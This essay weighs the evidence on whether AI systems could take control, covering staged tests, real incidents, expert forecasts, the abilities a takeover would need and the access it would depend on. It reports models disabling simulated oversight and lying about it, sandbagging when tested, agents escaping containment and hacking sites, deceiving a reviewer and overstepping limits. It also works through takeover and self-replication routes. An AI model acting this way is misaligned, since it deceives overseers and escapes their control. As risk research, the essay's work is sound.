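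In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no observation could contradict. Barnett and his co-authors point out that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence of its goals, because its developer trained it until it sounded friendly.

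This reply is reasonable in terms of odds. If the same training would make a safe model and a dangerous one sound equally friendly, then friendliness neither raises nor lowers the chance that a model is dangerous. Barnett and colleagues compare the suspicion to wondering whether a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. A poisoner would bring cookies too, so the cookies aren't evidence against poison, but people eat them because they already know that very few coworkers are poisoners. Nobody has comparable knowledge about AI systems more capable than today's, so the two sides are mostly arguing about how likely danger is before considering how friendly a model sounds.

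In a summary published by IEET, the philosopher John Danaher compares Bostrom's treacherous turn to the argument some believers make that God may allow suffering for reasons people can't understand. That argument protects belief in God from the evidence of suffering, but it also makes it hard to infer God's intentions from anything else that happens. Similarly, if a machine's good behaviour never reveals anything about its aims, developers can't use behaviour to identify a safe machine.

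People who believe an AI system could be hiding dangerous aims can make their view testable by naming observations that would count against it. For example, researchers could deliberately train hidden aims into some models and check whether other researchers, who don't know which models these are, can detect the aims. If they nearly always could, and the same methods found nothing in ordinary models, the danger would be less likely. People who expect AI to stay controllable should also name observations that would count against their view, since the mostly good behaviour of today's systems fits it but doesn't show what much more capable systems would do.

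### Tests and staged scenarios

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, a loss of control would require a system with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise calls for evidence about whether systems have such abilities and how often and why they would use them.

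Laboratory tests are best for measuring ability, because researchers can repeat them, change one condition at a time and compare models. If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do that task, at least under those conditions. Failure is weaker evidence of inability, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or clearer instructions. The tasks also tend to be well defined, with no one trying to stop the model.

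Staged scenarios are better for studying tendencies. Researchers invent a situation in which a model could gain by misbehaving and see what it does. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that were told to reach a goal "at all costs" and disabled a simulated oversight system, then made false statements about it. This shows that the models can behave this way under such an instruction, but not how often they would in ordinary use, because the instruction almost encourages it. Researchers can learn more by removing the instruction and seeing how much of the behaviour remains.

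Both kinds of test become less useful when models recognise them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, and in some experiments models scored lower than usual when told that a high score would restrict their use.

Suppose a safe model passes a safety test 99% of the time and a dangerous one passes 30% of the time. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous should lower that estimate to about 3% after a pass. If the dangerous model learns to recognise the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to 9.6%. A failure still raises it to about 36%, because the dangerous model fails five times as often as the safe one. Developers should therefore take a failure seriously even if the model has passed many similar tests.

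Evaluators are trying to design tests that models can't recognise as tests or cheat on, but have only partly succeeded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that penalising such behaviour can teach a model to evade monitoring. Developers can also compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves on real work, although they then have to detect any misbehaviour in that work themselves.

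Even an accurate test result may not apply to later systems. Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into the periods before and after AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, and say that people can test their ideas only in the first. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a large middle ground between the two. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through similar stages, in which people can see problems and correct them. If so, tests on each generation would be a fair guide to the next, provided the differences between generations stayed small and the models didn't hide what they could do.

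### Incidents in real use

Researchers don't script an incident in real use, so it can reveal ability, tendency and opportunity together. It can also reveal how people respond, which laboratory tests usually leave out. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the July incident was followed by questions from Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures by two other AI companies and a bill to ban superintelligence. These responses were quick, but they don't show whether people could stop a more capable system.

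Incidents are difficult to count because the same one can appear in more than one entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI and uses AI to summarise them. One entry, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), attributes the attack on Hugging Face to a single agent. A later entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), refers to thousands of agents and includes the same attack alongside the takeover of a programming site. Anyone who counted entries would count the attack twice. If the attack were four times as likely when some claim is true as when it is false, counting it twice would raise a person's confidence in that claim from 10% to 64%, instead of to 31%.

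People also disagree about what kind of incident it was. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls it an early example of AI that has "gone rogue", while noting that the models kept running on OpenAI's computers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites the economist Samuel Hammond, who reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that standard, the agents misbehaved but did not go rogue. Unless researchers settle what counts as a failed attempt before the next incident, people will probably choose the definition that suits their view.

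Outsiders hear only about incidents that somebody notices and discloses, and they rarely know how many agents did similar work without causing trouble. Investigations can also be limited in scope. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* said that METR's review of the July incident would be brief and would answer specific questions, not search comprehensively for root causes.

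### Historical analogy

Tests and incidents show only the early steps of a possible takeover. History includes complete cases, from a small initial advantage to lasting control, but people have to choose which cases resemble AI. In a 2023 exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, participants sceptical of AI catastrophe started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Worried participants started from the observation that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. Both patterns are real, and each group's choice between them largely determined its answer.

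An analogy is more useful if the same mechanism operates in both cases. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which shaped humans to survive and reproduce but left them with unpredictable tastes, such as a liking for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can act on the brain only through genes, which hold far less information than a brain, whereas training adjusts a model's parameters directly. They think training is more like raising a child, whose values usually resemble those of the surrounding culture. Researchers can test this disagreement by predicting how existing models will behave in unfamiliar situations from what they learned in training.

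### What experts think

In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described early signs of the relevant abilities but said they were too weak to enable a loss of control, partly because agents couldn't work independently for long enough. It also found too little evidence to determine whether today's abilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control, and reported that experts disagreed greatly about how likely one was.

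After the July incident, the UN panel found that stopping the agents did not guarantee that people could reliably control more capable ones. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety. Its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for such a loss.

The tone changed partly because the definitions differ. In the February report, losing control means that regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. The UN panel defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, a condition that is much easier to meet. The two assessments are not fully independent, since Bengio also chaired the earlier report. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN panel had close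 ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing. Such ties are a good reason to check the panel's reasoning, but they don't show which way it might be wrong.

Surveys produce more precise numbers, but often about something other than whether AI could take control. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it did, their median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting near-term events, gave a median of 2047. A forecaster who gave the experts' median answers would put the chance by 2050 at 40%, which is half of the 80%.

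These dates suggest how long AI might remain below people in general ability, but not whether it could take control in the meantime. The definition also requires a commercially available system, so a model a company kept to itself would not count. Small differences in wording can matter too. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report from the same panel after readers spotted an error about whether people were giving their own forecasts or predicting what others would say.

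The panel's experts expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete with 80% reliability software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, before the survey had closed. This is one reason to give the 2050 date little weight, though progress on software tasks may be a poor guide to progress in every occupation.

In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him saying the company doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he considered the risk from existing models low. His estimate is therefore mostly about future systems. It fits Bostrom's view at least as well as it fits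 the claim that an unfinished system of roughly human ability could take control of humans.

Hubinger's job is to study this problem, and he sees unreleased models. But people who already fear AI are more likely to take such a job, so agreement among his colleagues is weaker evidence than agreement among people chosen at random would be. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, told Fortune (2026) that senior employees are more concerned. This could be because they know more, or because the most concerned people stay longest.

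In a 2023 exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why such estimates differ. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, so their estimates don't represent those of experts in general. After both groups spent eight weeks reading and arguing, the worried group's median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. In odds, these are 1 to 4 and about 1 to 830. To move from the sceptics' median to the worried group's, someone would need evidence about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe were coming as if it weren't. That is equivalent to nearly four independent observations as strong as the fourfold one described earlier.

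The groups were much closer about the long run. Under a broader definition of very severe harm from AI, which included a large fall in population or well-being, the worried group gave a 40% chance over the next thousand years and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450.

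Track records don't show whether to trust experts or superforecasters more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's larger 2022 tournament, 38 questions about the near future had answers by mid-2025, and the institute found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

The two groups in the 2023 exercise also wanted different evidence. The worried participants cared most about progress in alignment, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour or lethal technology. One of the best questions for both groups was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

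## Which abilities taking control would need

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team of three studied only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try to. They started from the hypothesis that no scenario would clearly show AI to be an extinction threat.

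The team found that causing human extinction would be very hard, but not impossible. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team worried more about combinations of engineered diseases and about the deliberate mass production of powerful greenhouse gases, though either would be immensely difficult to carry out.

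In every scenario, AI would need four things. First, it would need the aim of causing extinction. Second, it would need control of physical systems that could do so, such as weapons or chemical plants. Third, it would need to persuade people to help and hide its actions for long enough. Fourth, it would need to keep operating without people, since it would still have to kill the last survivors after society had collapsed. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four was missing. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) adds that AI could still do considerable damage if people gave it enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

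Taking control of humans would be easier than killing all of them. An AI system with ten nuclear warheads couldn't kill everyone, but it might be able to make a government obey. It wouldn't have to reach every remote village, and it could leave people running the power stations. RAND's fourth requirement therefore applies only to a system that aims to do without people. RAND's first requirement is an aim, not an ability, so a very capable system might lack it.

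### Six abilities

Other scenarios add abilities missing from RAND's list. In Karnofsky's, copies of an AI system earn money, break into computers and recruit helpers. Bostrom's system is also good at strategy and inventing technology. Together with RAND's requirements, these scenarios give six abilities: breaking into computers, persuasion, long-term planning, earning money, scientific work and running physical machinery. How many of them a system needs depends on how much control it is trying to take.

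| | Influence | Control of one domain | Takeover with people still working | Takeover without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion | Not needed | Needed, unless the owners give access | Very useful | Very useful |
| Persuasion | Needed | Sometimes useful | Needed, unless money or threats can replace it | Needed until machines replace people |
| Long-term planning | Not needed | Some | Needed | Needed |
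| Earning money | Not needed | Some, to pay for computing power | Needed, unless the system can steal what it needs | Needed until it controls its own supplies |
| Scientific work | Not needed | Useful for finding security holes | Useful, especially for weapons | Needed |
| Running machinery | Not needed | Only if the domain is physical | Useful | Needed |

Persuasion can be enough for a system to gain influence, and people may give it influence even without being persuaded. The July agents controlled parts of two networks using mainly computer intrusion. The last column requires much more, because the system would have to mine, manufacture and repair everything it used. A secret takeover would also require using most of these abilities without being caught, which tests rarely measure.

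### Persuasion

AI can already argue better than people who argue for a living, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The first experiment used ten British policy proposals, and its conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

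AI beat all the human persuaders, including 56 debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had strong incentives to do well: they chose the proposals themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
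| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching from the AI | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. It didn't reliably make them more persuasive. But when the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length, written at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the number of claims correlated closely with how far people changed their minds. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

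So the advantage seems to come largely from volume. It might be much smaller in a phone call or a meeting, where nobody can take in 300 words at once. AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, although by then the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised them by 7 pence. This is better evidence than a survey answer because people gave up real money, but the amounts were small. Persuading someone to donate a windfall to a good cause is also very different from persuading an engineer to disable an alarm.

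All these people had agreed to discuss the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who hadn't. They built a chatbot much like the popular ones and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used the ordinary version, and some of these finished with a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

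Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero effect, but a more sensitive measure combining three questions showed a small effect.

The chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. People who got more of these messages were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a real argument. Users also rated the covert version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

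Velez and colleagues deliberately restrained their chatbot and changed only its instructions, so a company that trained a model to persuade might do better. Their result is still good evidence that a chatbot could not easily and secretly persuade a whole population. It is weaker evidence about takeover, because a system might need to persuade only a few people in the right jobs, and could talk to each of them for as long as they were willing.

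A more persuasive system would then have to approach fewer people. Suppose it wanted ten helpers and one person in 1,000 would agree. It would have to ask about 10,000 people, and if one in 1,000 reported the request, it could expect about ten reports. If one person in ten would agree, it could ask only 100 people, and at the same reporting rate there would be a 90% chance that nobody reported it. Neither experiment measured the two rates that matter most here, which are how often people agree to help with something they suspect is wrong and how often they tell someone about the request.

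### Computer security and scientific work

Computer intrusion is probably the ability in which AI has improved most visibly in 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests it with "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range based on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder ranges. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models have now solved the hardest, which has stronger security and no way in planted by its designers. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

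Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power. Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the true success rate on this network were below about 78%.

The conditions helped the model, though, because the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, a set-up error gave it a head start, and no security team was watching. The lack of a security team matters most for takeover, because to keep control, a system would have to stay in the network after people started looking for it.

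Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is taking the result seriously anyway. It titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. OpenAI had already said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber abilities at first, according to *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026).

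On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps online data private. The companies told the US government and are withholding the methods. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had planned to take several years to move their own systems to those standards, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

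One objection to Amodei's forecast was that the internet is too varied for a single kind of break-in to work everywhere. But very different networks may rely on the same mathematical method, so a weakness in that method could undercut the objection. How much it would do so depends on which methods are affected and how hard the weaknesses are to exploit, and the companies haven't said either. Defenders do have a replacement ready, and they heard about the problem from the people who found it.

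The cryptography work also counts as science, and it suggests where AI is strongest. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two findings researchers had made with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme. The other was a better attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Neither affected any system in use.

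*some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the HAWK attack is easier for other people to check than the AES result. Anyone can run the attack against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it works. Many of the year's most exciting mathematical results have also been easy to check. The AES result is subtler, and although computer-checked proofs can help, an expert may still have to confirm that the theorem expresses the right claim.

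Much of the science a takeover might need, such as developing a new weapon, robot or factory process, requires physical tests, which take materials, equipment and time. Even in AI research, where most experiments run on computers, agents in mid-2026 did the engineering well but were poor at choosing among ideas. AI's success in mathematics and cryptography is strong evidence that it can find flaws in software and codes, but much weaker evidence about whether it could secretly develop a working weapon.

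### Planning and money

Zero Energy partly tests planning, because it required a long series of steps towards a goal. But it took hours, while Karnofsky's scenario takes years. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had six days and settled on weak ideas early. METR has also found that agents' strategic judgment is weak, even when their technical work is good.

An agent that writes a faulty program can notice and fix the error, so even an unreliable agent can finish a long project. Getting caught carrying out a secret plan is much harder to undo. A system with a 99% chance of escaping notice each day would have a 3% chance of going unnoticed for a year. At 99.9% a day, the chance would be 69%. Tests that let agents retry after every failure may therefore make them look better suited to a secret plan than they are.

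The charity experiment is a useful measurement of the ability to raise money, but the sums were tiny. At 21 pence a conversation, raising £1 million would take nearly five million conversations, and the donors had just been given the money. Crime may raise more. Sabin reports that hackers have begun to use AI agents to extort companies and run surveillance, and that Google and Anthropic recently described several attacks in which hackers used swarms of agents. Anthropic saw some attackers switch to open models after Claude's safeguards hindered them.

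In these cases, people chose the victims and kept the proceeds. An AI system acting for itself would also have to hold and spend the money without anyone freezing the account. A better test would give agents a small budget and several months to run a business that had to pay for its own computing power, while customers tried to cheat them and competitors copied their products. Profit would be a more convincing measure than a score on a planning exercise, provided the researchers didn't keep rescuing the business.

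### Physical work

The ability to run machinery matters most for a takeover that doesn't rely on human workers. Suppose a factory robot packed parts correctly 96% of the time. One failure in 25 is acceptable if a worker is there to pick up the dropped part, but harder to tolerate if no workers are left.

RAND has separately warned that advances in robotics and in leading AI models could together increase the risks to national security. With more robots, an AI system would have more machines to use and fewer people to persuade. But to do without people altogether, it would need robots that could repair other robots, replace worn-out chips, and maintain the mines and factories that supply the parts. Until robots can do that work, a system that got rid of people would lose the workers who maintain it.

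### Whether AI would need every ability at once

A list like this can make takeover look very unlikely. Suppose takeover requires five abilities, and at some future date there is an 80% chance that AI will have each one at the required level. If the five are independent, the chance that AI has them all is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten abilities, it would be 11%. Dividing the same abilities into smaller ones can lower the result further, so the independence assumption needs to be justified.

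The abilities an AI system would need to take control probably aren't independent of one another. Developers train general models on many kinds of work, and a better model tends to be better at most of them, so evidence that a system has one ability makes it more likely that it has the others. Some abilities can also substitute for others. A system that can't build a robot might pay a mechanic to do it, and one that can't earn money might steal computing power.

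| Assumption about the five abilities | Chance that AI has enough |
|---|---|
| All are necessary and independent | 33% |
| They are independent, but help from people replaces each missing one half the time | 59% |
| All are necessary, but once AI has one, each further one is 95% likely | 65% |
| They are independent, and any four are enough | 74% |
| All are necessary and always arrive together | 80% |

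The 80% is invented, so the table shows only how much the answer depends on how the abilities are related. Abilities can improve at the same time and still reach the necessary level years apart. If a takeover needs all of them, it isn't possible until the last one reaches that level.

An AI system could use people to make up for some missing abilities more easily than others. People already do the world's physical work, and many would do a little more of it for an employer they had never met. Hiring someone to do the long-term planning would be harder, because a planner has to know what the plan is for. Using people instead of robots would make the engineering easier, but it would also make the plan harder to keep secret, since any of them might reveal it.

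Another objection is that no single system is likely to be the best at everything. The best human negotiator is almost never also the best chemist, and the top AI systems may be specialised too. Specialisation would matter less if several systems worked together, as specialists in a company do, although they would need to share an aim and be able to rely on each other.

The objection is stronger if it concerns the defenders, whose AI will also be improving. To take control, a system has to overcome the people and machines trying to stop it, not just reach a fixed level of skill. A 33% or 80% chance of having the abilities is therefore not the chance of taking control.

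### Whether skill in tests adds up to power

Sceptics doubt that the scores predict much about success in a world where other people are also making plans. Test designers choose the task, provide what it needs and decide what counts as success. In real life, suppliers deliver late, allies change their minds, and an opponent may do something nobody has tried before. A new aircraft or chip factory takes years to build even with thousands of excellent engineers, because much of that time goes to testing and construction.

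Political power may be even harder to acquire by being clever. Leaders who conquered or transformed countries usually had followers who knew, admired or feared them. An AI system that could only send messages might need a human to be its public face, and would then depend on that person's loyalty. Nobody is deliberately training commercial AI to take over the world. Developers find and correct the flaws that make a model worse at its job, so flaws that would matter only in a takeover might survive.

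Some of the measurements support the sceptics. When Velez and colleagues tested persuasion in everyday use instead of an arranged conversation, its effect was about a tenth as large. Zero Energy had no defenders. Many of the most impressive results in mathematics and cryptography came on problems whose answers people could check.

The main reply is that companies want AI to run projects and eventually whole organisations, not just pass tests. That means planning years ahead, managing budgets, persuading customers, hiring and directing staff, protecting computer networks and operating machinery. Large companies do nearly everything on the list of six. Developers wouldn't have to train AI for a takeover, because ordinary commercial work would provide much of the practice, including in dealing with unreliable people and unexpected events.

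This is a good reply to the claim that AI will be skilled only in tests, but it is less convincing about what happens once people resist. A company's suppliers honour its contracts partly because courts enforce them, its bank protects its money, and the police come if someone breaks in. A system that tried to take control would lose much of that support as soon as people understood what it was doing. Running a company well doesn't teach anyone how to keep control of it while the bank, the courts and the staff are trying to take it back.

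In Karnofsky's scenario, though, the copies look like an ordinary business for a long time. During that period, the skill they would need is running organisations, and they could rely on the law and the banks. The sceptics' argument is strongest for the last part of a takeover, when people know they have an opponent.

The best test would therefore start with ordinary management and add opposition later. Researchers could put a team of AI agents in charge of a simulated company for several months, on a sealed network and with play money. Hundreds of paid participants would act as its staff, customers, competitors, auditors and security team, and the defenders could use AI too. Some AI teams would just run the company, while others would have a secret assignment to keep control of its accounts, computers and robots after the owners ordered them to hand everything over. Teams of experienced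 human managers would get the same assignment for comparison.

Before the trial, the researchers would test each model on the six abilities separately, and both sides would have to predict from those scores how often the agents would keep control. Sceptics should expect the agents to do far worse than the scores suggest, and newer models to improve on the tests without lasting much longer against the owners. People who think the skills carry over should expect the agents to keep control for about as long as the human managers, and for longer with each new model. Some trials should also leave out the security team. If the agents kept control only in those trials, live opposition would explain their failure in the others. If they couldn't run the honest company, they would not yet be able to combine their separate skills well.

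## The gap between ability and access

Even an AI system with every ability it needed to take control would start with access only to what people had connected it to. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues focus on where people use a system, what it could affect from there, and what they permit it to do, rather than on its abilities. A bookkeeping assistant linked to a company's bank could affect a lot of money, but if a person has to approve each payment, it has no permission to move any on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also considers how critical the connected systems are, since the same error does more damage in a power grid than on a shop's help desk.

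### What people grant and can take back

| Kind of access | Who grants it | How people can withdraw it | Whether ability alone can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Whoever owns the computer, account or data | Cancel passwords and keys, or disconnect the system | Often, until the owner notices |
| Computing power | Developers, cloud companies and other owners of chips | Stop renting out the machines, or switch them off | A few machines perhaps, thousands much less easily |
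| Money | Customers, employers and investors, usually through a bank | Stop paying, or freeze the account | Some, though large sums are hard to keep and spend |
| Physical machinery | Owners and operators | Cut the power, or run the machines by hand | Only where machines already take orders over a network |
| Legal authority | Legislatures, courts, and the owners and officials who sign things | Dismiss the official, change the law or go to court | No |
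| People's help | Each person | Refuse, resign or report it | Sometimes, by persuasion, payment or threats |

People are quickly giving AI agents permission to do more. Agents act through tools, which are small programs that let a model do things such as search a database or send an email. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, grew from 27% to 65% of use. Most of this use was for software work, typically editing files, but payment tools were also growing fast. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show how often agents used a tool or whether they had to ask a person first.

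AI helped write 62% of the new tool packages in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. A person normally still has to install a tool before an agent can use it. But if someone lets an agent write and install its own tools, the agent can expand its own permissions.

An owner can cancel a password in seconds, but only if they remember that it exists. A capable system might also get new permissions just by asking. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems could manipulate badly informed users into granting more access than a task requires. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they want each system to have only the access it needs for its task.

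Money is harder to get and keep. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes what an agent would need to support itself. Today's agents run on a sponsor's accounts, and the sponsor can shut them down by closing those accounts. An agent that earned at least as much as it spent could keep running after its sponsor lost interest, but the company hosting it could still shut it down. It would become very hard to stop only if it could start new copies faster than people removed them.

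That last condition works like an epidemic. Suppose 1,000 copies are running, new ones add 5% a day, and people remove 10% a day. After 90 days, about 10 would be left. If the rates were swapped, there would be about 80,000. So a small group of copies that people remove slowly could be a bigger problem than a large group they remove quickly.

There is little evidence that agents can meet even the first condition, covering their own costs. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week from 2,000 blog posts, and a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. Models have improved a lot since then, but in April 2026 Qu and colleagues knew of no thorough test that counted both what an agent earned and what it spent. An agent also has no legal identity, which makes it hard to open a bank account. Digital currencies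 partly get around this, but someone selling land or a long-term electricity contract will usually want to know who the buyer is.

An AI system can't gain legal authority through skill alone, because that authority depends on recognition by courts, banks and officials. If a system broke into a land registry and changed the owner's name, the real owner could still go to court. But a system can use legal authority through a person who has it. If a company director signs whatever the system drafts, the system is making the director's decisions, and the shareholders can stop this only by replacing the director or getting the director to read the drafts before signing them.

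Machines and people are scattered across the world, so both are harder to take over from a data centre. Even a robot that does well in trials works only where its owner has installed it, and someone nearby can usually unplug it. People can change their minds at any time. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) describes how an agent being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to deceive a volunteer into approving its work on a public software project, and stopped when someone challenged it in public.

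One kind of access often depends on another. Renting computers and paying helpers takes money, and keeping that money safe depends on the law. This helps people trying to stop a system, because freezing one account may stop both payments, though they would first have to know whose account it was.

### Inside the company that builds it

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies will deploy the world's most advanced AI systems internally before anyone else can use them. A model used inside the company that developed it starts with much of what an escaped copy would have to steal or buy. The developer owns or rents the chips and pays the bills. The model has permission to read and change important code because its job requires it, and the staff act on its results.

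Charnock, Moreno and colleagues call such jobs "privileged tasks" in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). The term covers work that shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, including producing training data, evaluating models and maintaining the systems that run them. Anthropic has said its staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of the model's development, and OpenAI's researchers used the company's coding agent, Codex, to help debug Codex's own training.

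This work gives a model influence over its successors. If a model with a hidden flaw writes some of the training examples for the next one, the flaw might pass to a more capable model even if the first one never leaves the company's computers, earns money or persuades anyone.

Outside the company, each step takes longer. A hospital has to wait for the model's release, negotiate a contract, satisfy its lawyers and security staff, and connect the model to its records. Physical products can take longer still. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation, the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls visiting a university where small robots delivered lunch. They worked so well that Lee wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later, the robot company had grown a lot, but its robots still weren't everywhere, even though they had needed no major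 breakthrough.

Like the AI Futures Project, Cotra expects the AI industry to move faster than that. In an essay from the start of 2026, Cotra predicts that AI will be widely used in the industry within a couple of years of becoming able to do the work. This seems right for software, because a company can use its own model on its own computers as soon as the model is ready. It is less obviously right for the chip factories and power stations that Cotra also has in mind, which have more in common with Lee's robots.

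Regulators have only partial information about how developers use their own models internally. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and submit summaries every quarter, and the European Union's code of practice asks how a model has helped develop or evaluate other models. Charnock and colleagues note that neither specifies what a developer must disclose about internal deployments. They would like companies to report, for example, how long agents work without a person steering them, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies worry that this would reveal their methods to competitors, so the proposal would let them publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

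People can also withdraw access most easily at the developer. A single management controls the computers, employs people who understand them, and can shut everything down without asking a court or a customer. But a shutdown would also stop the company's own work, and the disruption would be greater if AI was doing more of its research.

### What METR found in early 2026

The nonprofit METR has looked at how much agents could do with this access. Its *Progress Report March* (2026) summarises a risk assessment covering February and March 2026. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them.

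It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

METR's evidence of motive came from hard tasks, on which agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking extreme actions to gain long-term power.

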